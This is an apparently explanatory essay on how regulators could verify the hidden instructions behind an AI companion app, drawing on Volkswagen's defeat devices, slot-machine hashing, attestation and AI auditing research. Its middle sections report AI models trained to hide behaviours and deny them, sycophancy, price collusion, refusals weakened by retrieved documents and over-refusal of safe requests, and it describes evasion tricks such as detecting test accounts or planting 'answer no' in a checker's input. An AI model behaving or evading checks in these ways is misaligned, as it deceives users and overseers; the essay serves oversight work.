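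An order covering operator instructions could let either side send them to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or a state attorney general after giving the operator a few days' notice. Companies could reasonably fear that a plaintiff's lawyer would threaten to report them unless they paid a larger settlement. The order could reduce that danger by barring both sides from giving up the right to report in a settlement, since the lawyer could not then offer silence in exchange for money. The officials who received the instructions would still need to keep them confidential. With the FTC, the lawyer could more safely describe the problem and let the agency demand the instructions itself, because instructions obtained that way would be exempt from FOIA.

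## Checking that the filed version is the one running

Officials, judges and outside experts who read Mira's instructions in confidence depend on the company to show them the right text. If it files one version and runs another, they will study something no user encounters. Volkswagen deceived American regulators in much this way with its diesel cars. Casino regulators, who have a simpler product to check, compare the program inside a slot machine with the one they approved.

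### The software Volkswagen left out

Engine computers often change how a car cleans its exhaust, for example while a cold engine warms up. Under the Environmental Protection Agency's *Information requirements* (2011), a carmaker that wanted to sell a model in the United States had to list every such "auxiliary emission control device", with what it sensed, what it controlled and why the car needed it. The company also had to explain why each one wasn't a defeat device, which is broadly one that weakens the pollution controls in normal driving without an accepted reason, such as protecting the engine from damage.

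Volkswagen filed its applications and met officials to describe its diesel technology in detail, but left out the software that recognised the official emissions test. It admitted this in a 2017 plea agreement with the US Department of Justice. During the test, the cars kept nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful exhaust gases, below the legal limit. In ordinary driving, the software weakened the controls and emissions rose to as much as 40 times the limit. Regulators certified the cars based on what Volkswagen had told them. About 590,000 were sold, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

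A reviewer can question a suspicious entry in a list, but not a missing one. The laboratory test should have made up for this weakness, but regulators had published its exact pattern of speeds so that anyone could repeat it, and Volkswagen used that pattern to detect when a car was being tested.

Carmakers also had to report changes they made after approval. Around 2014, Volkswagen told regulators that a software update would improve its cars, but not that the update also made the cars better at detecting a test. Huahai's description of its valsartan process had a similar fault, since regulators knew about the change but not why it mattered.

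### Three cars on the road

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, awarded West Virginia University about $69,387 to measure what diesel cars emitted outside the laboratory (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016). The team installed portable measuring equipment in three cars and drove them on five Californian routes, covering motorways, city streets and hills (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*). They also drove one car nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State. California's regulator tested two of the cars on rollers in its laboratory.

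| Car | Nitrogen oxides on the five routes | Official test on rollers |
|---|---|---|
| A | 15 to 35 times the limit | Passed |
| B | 5 to 20 times the limit | Passed |
| C | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on the hilly route | Not tested |

On the rollers, car A emitted about half the legal limit and car B a little over a third. The researchers had checked all three cars and found no fault codes. They had started the road tests with warm engines, which normally pollute less than cold ones, so a cold start couldn't explain the difference. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later confirmed that the two high-emitting cars were Volkswagens.

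Thompson and his colleagues had found a large discrepancy but not its cause, and they warned against drawing general conclusions from three cars. When California's regulator and the EPA asked Volkswagen to explain the discrepancy, supervisors at the company decided to hide the software while appearing to cooperate. They offered false explanations and supposed repairs for more than a year. On 18 September 2015, 16 months after the study, the EPA accused Volkswagen of breaking the law. A week later, it announced that it would screen cars for defeat devices.

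An official who opens a test account with Mira is in a similar position to the laboratory that tested Volkswagen's cars on rollers. The operator's server could recognise a new account on a government network, or a standard list of test questions, and use the filed instructions only for that account. Conversations with real users would be much harder to fake. The Volkswagen case also suggests that outsiders with a small budget can find a discrepancy, but that getting the explanation may require someone with legal powers.

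### Searching the engine software

Regulators might have found the deception earlier if they had examined the software. In 2017, *How They Did It*, by Contag, Li and colleagues, described a program that automatically searched for this kind of defeat device. The supplier Bosch made the engine computer and apparently wrote all the code, while carmakers adjusted its settings for each model. The researchers collected copies of the software from Volkswagen's portal for repair shops and from car enthusiasts who modify their engines. They also got much of the technical documentation from the enthusiasts and couldn't be certain it was authentic, but they checked key parts against the code.

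Their program looked for code that compared a car's journey with stored patterns. It tried 963 copies of the software and analysed 924, taking less than two minutes each on average. It found a possible defeat device in 406 of them, and in 333 of those at least one stored pattern was active. These shares don't describe all of Volkswagen's cars, because the researchers used whatever copies they could get.

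In the other 73 copies, the settings had switched off every pattern. A regulator who read only the code could not have told these copies from the active ones. An operator's filing has the same problem if it includes Mira's template but omits the settings that select a variant or the code that decides which users get it.

The program could find only a kind of deception that the researchers already knew about. They also found a timer-based defeat device in the Fiat 500X, but they did so by hand, and their program wasn't built to detect it. Before the scandal, the EPA could have demanded detailed settings and technical descriptions from Volkswagen within 15 business days, but it had little reason to until the road tests.

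### How regulators check a slot machine

Casino regulators can compare the approved program with the one in use without first suspecting a problem. The Nevada Gaming Commission's *Regulation 14* (2026) requires manufacturers to get approval for a new machine and for any later change to its control program, the software that determines whether a player wins. Private laboratories registered with the state can inspect and certify machines. The laboratory or regulator records a hash of the approved version, which the industry often calls its signature. An inspector can then visit a casino, compute the hash of the program in a machine and compare it with the recorded one. The hashes will differ if anyone has altered the program.

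Older gambling machines keep their program on a chip that is "incapable of being altered while installed", according to the Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Technical Standard 1*. Newer storage is easier to rewrite. Under the South Dakota Administrative Rules' *Control program requirements*, machines with rewritable storage must authenticate their own critical files. Other checks run through a central computer connected to the machines. Saskatchewan's gambling regulator, SLGA, includes requirements for verifying slot programs in its *Central Systems Slot Machine Standards* (2022).

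In some systems, the central computer sends each machine a fresh random number to include in the hash calculation, so the machine can't repeat a stored answer. But a machine running a different program could still pass by keeping a clean copy of the approved one and computing the hash from that. An inspector can detect this by reading the storage with separate equipment to check for a second program.

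A hash check catches unapproved programs. In 1989 Nevada regulators accused American Coin, which ran machines in bars and shops, of using programs that prevented players from winning the top jackpots. Comparing those programs with the approved ones would have exposed the difference. But the check can't find a fault in the approved program. In 2009 a gambler named John Kane discovered that a bug in Game King, a popular video poker machine, let him increase a bet after he had won it. The bug had been in the software for about seven years, and the affected machines would have passed a hash check. The method also depends on honest staff, since a corrupt inspector can tamper with the checking equipment.

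Nevada can keep the number of approvals manageable partly because it leaves most graphics, sound and animation out of the control program. An operator's text is harder to divide this way, because an instruction for Mira to sound hurt when a user leaves could pass for artistic detail but may keep that user subscribed. The regulator would therefore need hashes of the whole text.

Nevada also has physical machines to inspect, and manufacturers pay for the inspection of new and modified devices, according to the Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Gaming Device Submission Instructions* (2026). Mira's maker could pay for inspections too, but its server can send different instructions to every user. An inspector who checked the server on Tuesday would learn very little about what it sent on Monday, and so would need a record of past conversations.

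### A hash that doesn't reveal the prompt

An operator can prove later which text it was using without giving the regulator a copy now. It computes

C = H(salt, text)

where *text* is the exact wording, *salt* is a random number the operator has just generated, and *H* is a standard hash function such as SHA-256. The result, *C*, is 64 characters long, whatever the length of the prompt. The operator files *C* and keeps the text and the salt. If an inspector later asks for both, they can repeat the calculation. A match shows that the operator had that exact text when it filed *C*, because nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash.

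A hash can't be reversed, but someone can guess the text, hash the guess and see if it matches. Suppose Mira's maker files a plain hash of a separate setting for cancellations, which can be "explain at once", "explain if asked twice" or "never explain". A competitor could hash all three phrases and see which one matched. Long prompts can have the same weakness. Someone with a leaked copy of the March version could test thousands of guesses about the one line that changed in April.

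The salt prevents this because the guesser would have to guess the random number too. A 128-bit salt has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and trying them all at a trillion guesses a second would take about 10¹⁹ years. The operator needs a new salt for each filing, or anyone could see from two identical hashes that it had gone back to an old version. Salts should also have a fixed length so nobody can dispute where the salt ends and the text begins.

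The operator could escape the check by claiming to have lost the salt or the text, so a regulator should treat a hash that the operator can't open as never filed.

### A dated log of every version

Mira's maker would add an entry to a log whenever a template or one of its 48 variants went live. The log might look like this, with invented and shortened hashes:

| Live from | Template | Variant | Salted hash |
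|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March, 09:00 | 212 | Adult, monthly plan, search on | 9f2c… |
| 3 March, 09:00 | 212 | Adult, monthly plan, search off | 41d7… |
| 9 March, 14:30 | 213 | Adult, monthly plan, search on | c80a… |

Each entry would also include a hash of the entry before it, and the operator would send the latest hash to the regulator every hour. If the operator later rewrote the entry for 3 March, the hashes in every later entry would change and no longer match the regulator's copies. The software that puts a new prompt into use should write the entry, so that it records even unauthorized changes like the ones xAI reported.

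To check a conversation, an inspector would use its code to look up the template, variant and filled-in details behind each reply. They would then get the text and salt from the operator, recompute the hash and look for it among the versions in use at that time. Finally, they would fill in the template and compare the result with the text the model received.

That last comparison matters because an operator could put an instruction into a blank. If the value of FIRST_NAME were "Anna. Never explain how to cancel", the template would still match its filed hash. The filing should therefore limit what each blank can contain, and the software should reject anything else. Memory notes and retrieved web pages are harder to limit this way, so the inspector would have to read some of them.

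Ideally, someone other than the operator should record the text the model receives. Mira's model runs on another company's computers, and that host could keep its own hash of each input. Mira's maker would then need the host's help to falsify the record. When one company operates the chatbot and hosts its model, as xAI does with Grok, there is no independent record.

None of this needs new technology, but no AI regulator is publicly known to require it. Anthropic and xAI publish prompts but give readers no way to check that they match the ones in use.

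### How many conversations to check

If a share *p* of conversations used an unfiled version, the chance that *n* random checks would all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If 1 conversation in 100 used an unfiled version, the chance that 300 checks would all miss it is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent.

| Conversations using an unfiled version | Chance that 300 checks all miss it | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
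|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | Practically zero | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | 29,956 |

The number of checks needed doesn't depend on how popular the app is, so 300 would work as well for ten million conversations as for a hundred thousand. But a random sample can easily miss a practice aimed at a small group. If Mira used an unfiled version only for teenagers whose subscriptions were about to renew, that version might affect 1 conversation in 1,000 overall but 1 in 10 within that group. An inspector who sampled the group separately would need only 29 checks.

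Short episodes are easy to miss as well. Grok ran on an unintended set of instructions for 16 hours in July 2025. If an app's traffic is steady, 16 hours is about 2.2 percent of a month, and 300 checks on that month's conversations would miss the episode about once in 850 tries. The same 300 checks spread over a year would miss it 58 percent of the time. Running 300 checks a month on each of 5,000 operators would mean 1.5 million comparisons a month, so software would have to do them and pass only the mismatches to staff.

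The regulator should choose the conversations only after the operator has sent the log, so the operator can't prepare the right records in advance.

All these figures assume that the log is complete. If Mira's maker left out every conversation that used an unfiled version, the regulator could check the entire log and find nothing wrong. To test for this, the regulator could compare the number of logged replies with the number of requests on the host's bill. The two totals would rarely match exactly, because servers repeat failed requests, and an operator could hide a small number of conversations in that difference. The regulator could also search the log for the codes that users send in with complaints, since a real conversation that is missing from the log is strong evidence of a problem.

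### Proof from the hardware

Hardware attestation would make it harder for an operator to lie about what its server runs. Some processors have a protected area, often called an enclave, where a program can run and the computer's owner cannot read or alter it. When the program starts, the chip computes the program's hash and signs it with a secret key from the manufacturer. A regulator elsewhere can check the signature and compare the hash with the filed one.

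For Mira, the protected program would be the one that chooses a template, fills in the blanks and sends the text to the model. It could reject any template whose hash wasn't in the log. The regulator would need to examine this program once, and again whenever it changed, but wouldn't have to trust the operator's account of each conversation.

Putting the whole model in an enclave would be much harder. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) reports that limits on the size of enclaves make them inefficient and often impractical for this. It also reports that the protection on Nvidia's H100 and H200 AI chips was incomplete, so the computers needed separate isolation and their owners had to turn them off and on again to clear the memory. Full attestation would also require developers to share their code, and often their models. A program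 that only assembles prompts is small enough to run on an ordinary processor, which avoids most of these problems, but regulators couldn't use it to check text or filters that the developer adds afterwards.

The operator could also show the regulator the protected program while serving users from another computer. To prevent this, the model's host could accept requests only from the protected program. Apple has used a similar safeguard since 2024 in Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle some of its AI features. An iPhone sends requests only to servers that prove they are running software Apple has listed in a public log. Attestation can therefore work in a very large consumer service, although Apple has the advantage of designing both the phones and the servers.

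Attestation is weaker against someone who can open the computer. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University described TEE.fail, an attack that used less than $1,000 of equipment to read data passing between a processor and its memory. They extracted secret keys that let them forge attestations. Chipmakers generally don't promise protection against physical attacks, and an operator or host that wanted to deceive a regulator might own the computer. The regulator could require the machine to be in an independent data centre, which would add to the cost. No regulator is publicly known to use attestation to check operator instructions.

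### A checker that answers only yes or no

Shumailov and his colleagues also proposed a way to check a secret text without any official reading it. A company and a regulator would agree on a model, a question and the permitted answers. The model would read the company's files in a closed environment, answer only "yes" or "no", and then retain none of what it had read. In their example, the question was whether a business stored its customers' data unsafely. For Mira, the question might be "Do these instructions tell the model to withhold cancellation steps?"

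The same kind of checker could help with attestation when a company won't share its code. A public model would read the private code and report whether the code breaks an agreed rule. Shumailov and colleagues call this a "soft guarantee" because it depends on the model's judgement rather than a mathematical proof.

On a simpler task, they asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2024, to verify solutions to a puzzle about colouring networks. It was right on only 35 percent of a thousand random networks. Most of the solutions it accepted were correct, but it accepted only 14 percent of the correct ones. Models have improved a lot since then, and reading a page of English is a different task, so the result is a poor guide to how well a checker would work now. It does show why a regulator should measure both missed violations and false alarms. A checker that missed 86 percent of unlawful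 instructions would be of little use even if it never flagged a lawful one.

The operator also writes the text that the checker reads, so it could add a sentence telling the checker to answer "no", or reword an instruction until it passed. If the checker were freely available, the operator could practise on its own copy, a danger Shumailov and his colleagues recognised. The regulator could keep some of its questions secret, but the operator would then have less control over what the answers revealed. Each yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit, but 20 well-chosen questions can distinguish about a million possibilities.

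Running the checker would cost about $2,600 a year if 5,000 operators changed their instructions every week, each version had 2,000 tokens, and the model cost $5 per million tokens. That comes to 260,000 versions and 520 million tokens a year. Reviewing false alarms would cost more. If the checker wrongly flagged 2 percent of the versions, staff would have 5,200 false alarms to review, which at half an hour each would keep one or two people busy all year.

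Those staff would still need to read the instructions, because a company would need more detail than a checker's "yes" to answer an accusation. For a consumer regulator with the legal right to see Mira's prompt, a checker would mainly speed up the choice of which prompts to read. The proposal would be more useful to someone without that right. For instance, Mira's maker could ask whether the developer's hidden filter ever removes cancellation steps from an answer, and the developer could let a checker reply without showing its rules to a customer.

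## What reading the instructions does not reveal

If the regulator has the complete text of Mira's instructions and has confirmed that Mira is using it, the regulator knows what the operator told the model to do, but not how the model behaves. Some of Mira's behaviour may come from the developer's training, and some from instructions with effects that even their author didn't expect.

### Habits from training

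In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was markedly sycophantic. Its replies flattered users, and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traced the sycophancy to training. In the last stage of training, a developer has the model write many answers, scores them and adjusts the model to write more like the ones that scored well. OpenAI had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Its early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, had together weakened the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

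OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed ChatGPT's system prompt, which reduced much of the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the old model. An inspector who compared that week's prompts would have seen the emergency fix but not the change to the model that caused the problem.

*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) found that a prompt can partly suppress a habit a model learned in training. The paper describes a search for unwanted behaviour that models had picked up from their training data. The search found much less of this behaviour in Claude models when Anthropic's published prompts were in place, but still found some.

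OpenAI's own tests had missed the sycophancy. The update did well on standard tests, and the few users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company launched the update anyway. A regulator that can run a model therefore still needs to know what to test for.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how hard it is to find a trained behaviour that the prompt doesn't mention. They trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret political loyalty. Some versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from invented documents about it. The researchers then trained all the models not to admit to their behaviour. Each ran with a system prompt that identified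 it only as PRISM-4 from Nexus Research, so reading the prompts would not have revealed the behaviours.

An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per investigation and succeeded if any was right.

| What the agent could do | Investigations that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Chat with the model and set its system prompt | 35.5% |
| Also have it continue many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
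| Also have it write many messages as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| Also write the opening words of many of its answers | 51.6% |
| Also alter its internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

These rates are generous, because a regulator couldn't make ten accusations and count it as a success if only one was correct. But the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger one might do better.

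Ordinary chat was usually enough to find flattery, because flattery appeared in nearly every answer, but it often missed behaviour with a narrow trigger. One model gave gushing feedback only to people who said they worked at Anthropic. Sheshadri and colleagues describe how the agent caught this by having the model write users' messages. The model wrote "I am a researcher from Anthropic", and the agent noticed how differently it answered such people.

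Access to a model's internal activity was of limited help. For some of the models that opposed AI regulation, a tool that described this activity in words raised the success rate from 0 to 88 percent. But no internal tool did as well overall as the best prompting methods, and even those gave little advantage with models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. The European Commission's right to examine a model's weights would therefore not guarantee that it could find a behaviour like this.

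*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag the two harmless ones. However, the saboteurs had not been trained in concealment, and five models are too few to give a reliable success rate.

### What a single sentence can do

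Even the people who write a prompt can misjudge its effects. In April 2026 Anthropic added a line to the prompt for its programming tool, Claude Code, limiting the model to 25 words between tool uses and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. A regulator who read the line would almost certainly have approved it. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal tests had found no harm. After users complained, engineers deleted lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests. One test showed that the line lowered performance by 3 percent, and Anthropic removed it four days after releasing it.

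Wording can also affect what consumers pay. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. The agents' main task was to maximise long-run profit, and they could communicate only through their prices. The experiment used two versions of the instructions, neither of which suggested cooperation. One told the agents not to "take actions which undermine profitability", and the other reminded them that a lower price than the competitor's usually sells more.

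In 21 runs with each version, the agents generally set prices above the competitive level. Under the first version, prices were much higher and the firms' combined profits came close to monopoly profits. The agents' written plans also more often mentioned avoiding price wars.

Fish and colleagues then tried a remedy from economic theory, telling the agents to prefer early profits to later ones. Firms that care less about the future should have less reason to fear retaliation for a price cut. The average price was 1.685, compared with 1.689 without the instruction, and the agents' plans mentioned price wars more often.

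They repeated the first version with GPT-5.2 in February 2026. The average price was 1.79, well above the competitive price of 1.47 and not far below the monopoly price of 1.92. They didn't repeat the second version, so it is unclear whether newer models are still as sensitive to the difference in wording.

Personal details in a prompt can change answers too. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) told six commercial models that the user belonged to one of 50 groups, defined by traits such as religion, politics or health. They put this in either the system prompt or the user's message. They had the models describe all 50 groups, and a program scored how negative each description was. For five of the six models, the scores varied more from one kind of user to another when the information was in the system prompt.

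The models also ranked candidates for help in 40 scenarios, including organ transplants. When the system prompt identified the user as Black, Gemini 1.5 Pro imitated Black American speech in its answer and swapped its second and third choices for a transplant. It did neither when the user gave the same information in their own message.

Neumann and colleagues attribute the differences to where the information appeared, but the wording differed as well. Their system prompt also included an instruction to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity", which the user's message lacked. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about the effect of position, but better evidence that a line which sounds like ordinary personalisation can produce stereotypes, at least in models from 2024.

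Safety instructions have a similar problem, because a regulator could easily take detailed rules as a sign of a safer product. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested 72 system prompts on 13 models while keeping the users' requests the same. They separated a model's ability to tell unsafe requests from safe ones (*d′*) from its general reluctance to refuse (*c*):

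*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)  and  *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *H* is the share of unsafe requests the model refuses, *F* is the share of safe ones it refuses, and *z* converts each share into a position on a bell curve. More detailed prompts lowered *c* but had no clear effect on *d′*. Converted back into shares, the averages imply that a typical model would refuse about 75 percent of unsafe requests and 4.6 percent of safe ones under vague instructions, and about 80 percent and 5.8 percent under instructions that also covered doubtful cases.

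That might be a good tradeoff for Mira if the unsafe requests were about suicide methods. But a regulator would need both numbers to judge that, and neither is in the prompt. The figures are also approximate. An AI judge classified the answers, and a human checker agreed with it on only 69 percent of a small sample. The three most advanced models answered no more than 30 requests each under any prompt.

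How much a prompt matters also depends on the task. *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* (2026) found that the choice of prompt explained 43 percent of the variation in similarity between models' answers on school maths problems, but only 2 percent on a multiple-choice knowledge test. Mira's conversations have no set answers, so her instructions probably matter a good deal.

### Harmless parts in combination

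Reading an operator's instructions alone may not show how a chatbot will behave, because its software combines them with other text in every conversation. Similarly, the ordinary chemicals used to make the drug valsartan produced a carcinogen together. Even the date in the prompt can affect a model's test scores. Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Dating the Model*, gave nine models the same tests with each date of 2024 in the system prompt. The gap between a model's best and worst dates reached 6 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 14 on maths problems. No date was reliably better than the others.

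Those gaps are between the extremes of a whole year, so they exaggerate the usual day-to-day change. But GPT-5.1, to which OpenAI itself supplies the date, also varied by up to 4 points within one week. If a date can affect multiple-choice answers that don't depend on it, a regulator shouldn't assume that the number of days left on a subscription affects Mira only through the line that mentions it.

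Retrieved documents can weaken a model's refusals. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025) found that models with document search gave unsafe answers to many of the same questions as they did without it, and to some new ones. In an example from *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), a model refused to explain how to disperse a chemical agent, then answered when it also received documents relevant to the question. With random documents, it replied only that they didn't contain the information. The benchmark's results suggest that harmless documents can prompt a model to reveal dangerous knowledge from its own training. An inspector could therefore read every document in Mira's help library without detecting this risk.

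Memory notes are a particular concern for a companion app. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) compared models given notes from a memory system with models given the earlier chats themselves. Across three memory systems and five models, the notes increased sycophancy, largely because of the step that extracts them from the chats. *PersistBench* (2026) also found sycophancy and other failures caused by stored memories. Switching between prompts in the style of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini made no consistent difference, although that check used only 50 samples. OpenAI said that memory had worsened GPT-4o's sycophancy in some cases but that the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

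The program that assembles the model's input can also fail even when none of the texts change. In March 2026 Anthropic changed Claude Code to delete the model's old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug made the software delete it again on every later turn, so the model kept working without its earlier reasons for its choices. The change had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of test, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause. A similar bug could delete from Mira's input a user's request not to mention a dead relative.

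### Tests, reasons and complaints

The regulator therefore needs to be able to run Mira's whole configuration as well as read it, with realistic dates, documents and memories. Suppose she withholds the cancellation steps in 10 percent of test conversations without a particular line and 20 percent with it. About 200 conversations with the line and 200 without it would give an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. Repeating the test for all 48 versions of her instructions would take 19,200 conversations, which software could run. The regulator should test the developer's current model and repeat the test when the developer changes that model.

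The operator's log of prompt versions would show a regulator where to look if it also covered the model, settings and memory software, and gave a reason for each change. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) interprets a week of quick changes to xAI's "Ask Grok" prompt as repairs to behaviour that conflicted with the company's goals or users' preferences. Without the company's reasons, a regulator can't easily tell such a repair from an experiment on users. Developers' public notes may not help much. OpenAI admitted that it hadn't explained its changes to GPT-4o well enough in its release notes. It also hadn't announced the update proactively because it expected the change to be fairly subtle.

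Complaints can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. Anthropic said that specific examples from users helped it find the faults in Claude Code. At first it struggled to distinguish these reports from ordinary complaints, because three separate changes had affected different users at different times. A regulator could compare the dates of complaints with the change log to tell such causes apart. It shouldn't use satisfaction ratings instead, because a lonely user might rate Mira highly for begging them to stay, and reliance on users' approval contributed to the problem with GPT-4o.

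### Reading as evidence of intent

Despite these limits, regulators need to read the instructions as well as test the product. A test can show only that Mira avoids explaining how to cancel, which the operator could blame on the developer's training or chance. The line "Do not explain how to cancel unless they ask twice" makes that defence very hard to believe, because somebody had to write it.

A regulator doesn't always have to prove intent to establish a violation. In the United States, the FTC can generally act against a deceptive practice without showing that the company meant to deceive, but some penalties depend on what the company knew. Evidence of intent also helps a regulator decide whether to ask for a correction or seek a fine.

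The pricing experiments show why regulators can't rely on instructions that look innocent. Fish and colleagues point out that several merchants could use AI pricing in good faith, with nothing incriminating in their prompts, and still end up with prices that resemble a cartel's. Good faith wouldn't excuse them from checking the results. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance".

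Reading also makes testing more efficient. A tester who didn't know about Mira's rule for the last days of a subscription might try hundreds of conversations without triggering it. Someone who had read the template would set DAYS_TO_RENEWAL to 3 and see the effect at once. The agent in *AuditBench* had no such clue when it tested the model that favoured Anthropic's staff.

A regulator will probably find few lines as blatant as the one about cancelling. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) examined 407 leaked or reconstructed prompts from 62 companies and found mostly operating details, with much less about values or refusals. A prompt with no objectionable instructions is also weak evidence of good intentions, since a company could train the model to behave as such instructions would direct, or choose a model that already does.

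Even a blatant instruction doesn't show who in the company wanted it. An employee may have added it without permission, as xAI said of its instruction to ignore criticism of Musk and Trump. The change log could show who approved the instruction and whether anyone saw its effect. If the operator left the instruction in place despite having test results that showed Mira kept users from cancelling, it could no longer say it hadn't known.

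## Leaks, hacks and insiders at the authorities that hold secrets

If a regulator keeps Mira's instructions and change log, they could leak from the regulator too. Trading firms raised this danger when they fought Regulation AT, and past incidents partly support them. Hackers have broken into regulators' computers, officials have misused what they knew, agencies have released files by mistake, and people bound by court orders have violated them.

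### Hacks from 2016 to 2026

| Authority and date | What the hackers reached | Time until discovery | Main public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Securities and Exchange Commission, 2016 | Companies' unpublished earnings | About 5 months | September 2017 |
| European Medicines Agency, 2020 | Vaccine makers' documents and internal emails | Not public | December 2020 |
| Ofcom, 2023 | Some companies' confidential information, data on 412 staff | 16 days at most | June 2023 |
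| US chemical-security system, January 2024 | Possibly plants' security plans | 3 days | June 2024 |
| US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, 2023–2025 | About 150,000 emails | About 20 months | April 2025 |
| US federal courts, found in 2025 | Sealed case files | Reportedly years | August 2025 |
| European Commission, March 2026 | Website databases, names and emails | 5 days | March 2026 |
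| US insurance regulators' association, 2026 | Insurers' credit-rating data and financial reports | 15 days at most | June 2026 |
| European Commission, October 2026 | Names and emails of people taking online courses | Not public | November 2026 |

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) collects listed companies' reports through its EDGAR system. Companies can upload a test filing first, and some put their real, unpublished earnings in these tests. Clayton (2019), then the SEC's chairman, described how hackers got in and read them. The SEC (2019) accused a group of trading ahead of 157 earnings announcements and making $4.1 million. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Ukrainian Nationals Indicted in Computer Hacking and Securities Fraud Scheme* describes a case in which the hackers copied a filing six minutes after the company uploaded it, and an accomplice bought $2.4 million of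 its shares before the company announced its results that afternoon. The SEC noticed the intrusion in 2016 but didn't learn until August 2017 that anyone might have traded on the stolen figures.

Hackers took documents about Covid vaccines from the European Medicines Agency (EMA) while it was deciding whether to approve them. *Cyberattack* (Mezher, 2021) reported that Pfizer, BioNTech and Moderna all acknowledged that the hackers had accessed their material. Some of the stolen documents then appeared online, including confidential EMA emails from November 2020. EMA found that the hackers had altered some of the emails before they appeared, in ways that could undermine trust in vaccines. Someone who stole Mira's instructions could similarly add a shocking line before posting them. If the regulator held a salted hash of the real version, it could at least confirm that the posted text was different.

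Hackers attacked MOVEit, a file-transfer program that thousands of organisations used, and downloaded companies' information that Ofcom held. Ofcom (2023) said that the attack hadn't compromised its own systems.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran a website where chemical plants filed their security plans and lists of their weak points. CISA (2024) told the plants that hackers might have seen these documents between 23 and 26 January 2024, though it found no evidence that they took any. The Record reported that CISA had encrypted the data and kept the keys where the hackers couldn't reach them. Congress had let the law behind the programme expire six months earlier, but CISA was still storing the plans of plants it no longer regulated.

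The longest breach with reasonably clear dates was at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises American national banks. On 11 February 2025, the OCC noticed unusual activity between an administrative account and staff mailboxes (OCC, 2025). TechRadar's *US regulator OCC notifies Congress of major security breach* put the number of emails accessed at about 150,000, and Bloomberg News reported that the hackers had been reading them since June 2023. The OCC told bank chief executives in a letter that it was still working out how much sensitive information about banks' finances the hackers had seen. JPMorgan Chase and BNY reportedly stopped sending the agency some information electronically, so the breach made them less willing to share information with their supervisor, whether or not anyone ever uses the emails.

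Courts have had similar trouble protecting the sealed files that protective orders depend on. U.S. Courts' *Cybersecurity Measures Strengthened in Light of Attacks on Judiciary’s Case Management System* (2025) acknowledged "sophisticated and persistent" attacks. According to Bloomberg Government's *Federal Courts Said to Suffer Hack Similar to Earlier Breach* (2025), the hackers targeted weaknesses like those exploited in a 2020 intrusion. Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary Restricts Access to Sealed Records After Cyber Hack* relayed a report that Russian government hackers had lurked in the system, and said they were seeking sealed documents in espionage cases. The hackers probably had little interest in trade secrets, but the system held those too.

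### An AI regulator among the victims

The European Commission, which can demand AI developers' most sensitive files, disclosed three cyber incidents in 2026, according to Martin (2026) in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*. The January breach involved software from the company Ivanti.

In March, the hackers got in through Trivy, a program that organisations use to look for security flaws. The Commission had installed a tampered version as an ordinary update. CERT-EU (2026), which handles cybersecurity for EU institutions, found that the hackers obtained a key to the Commission's cloud accounts on 19 March. The first alerts came on 24 March, and on 28 March the criminal group ShinyHunters published 91.7 gigabytes of compressed data. The key could have given the hackers access to other Commission accounts, but CERT-EU found no sign that they used it that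 way.

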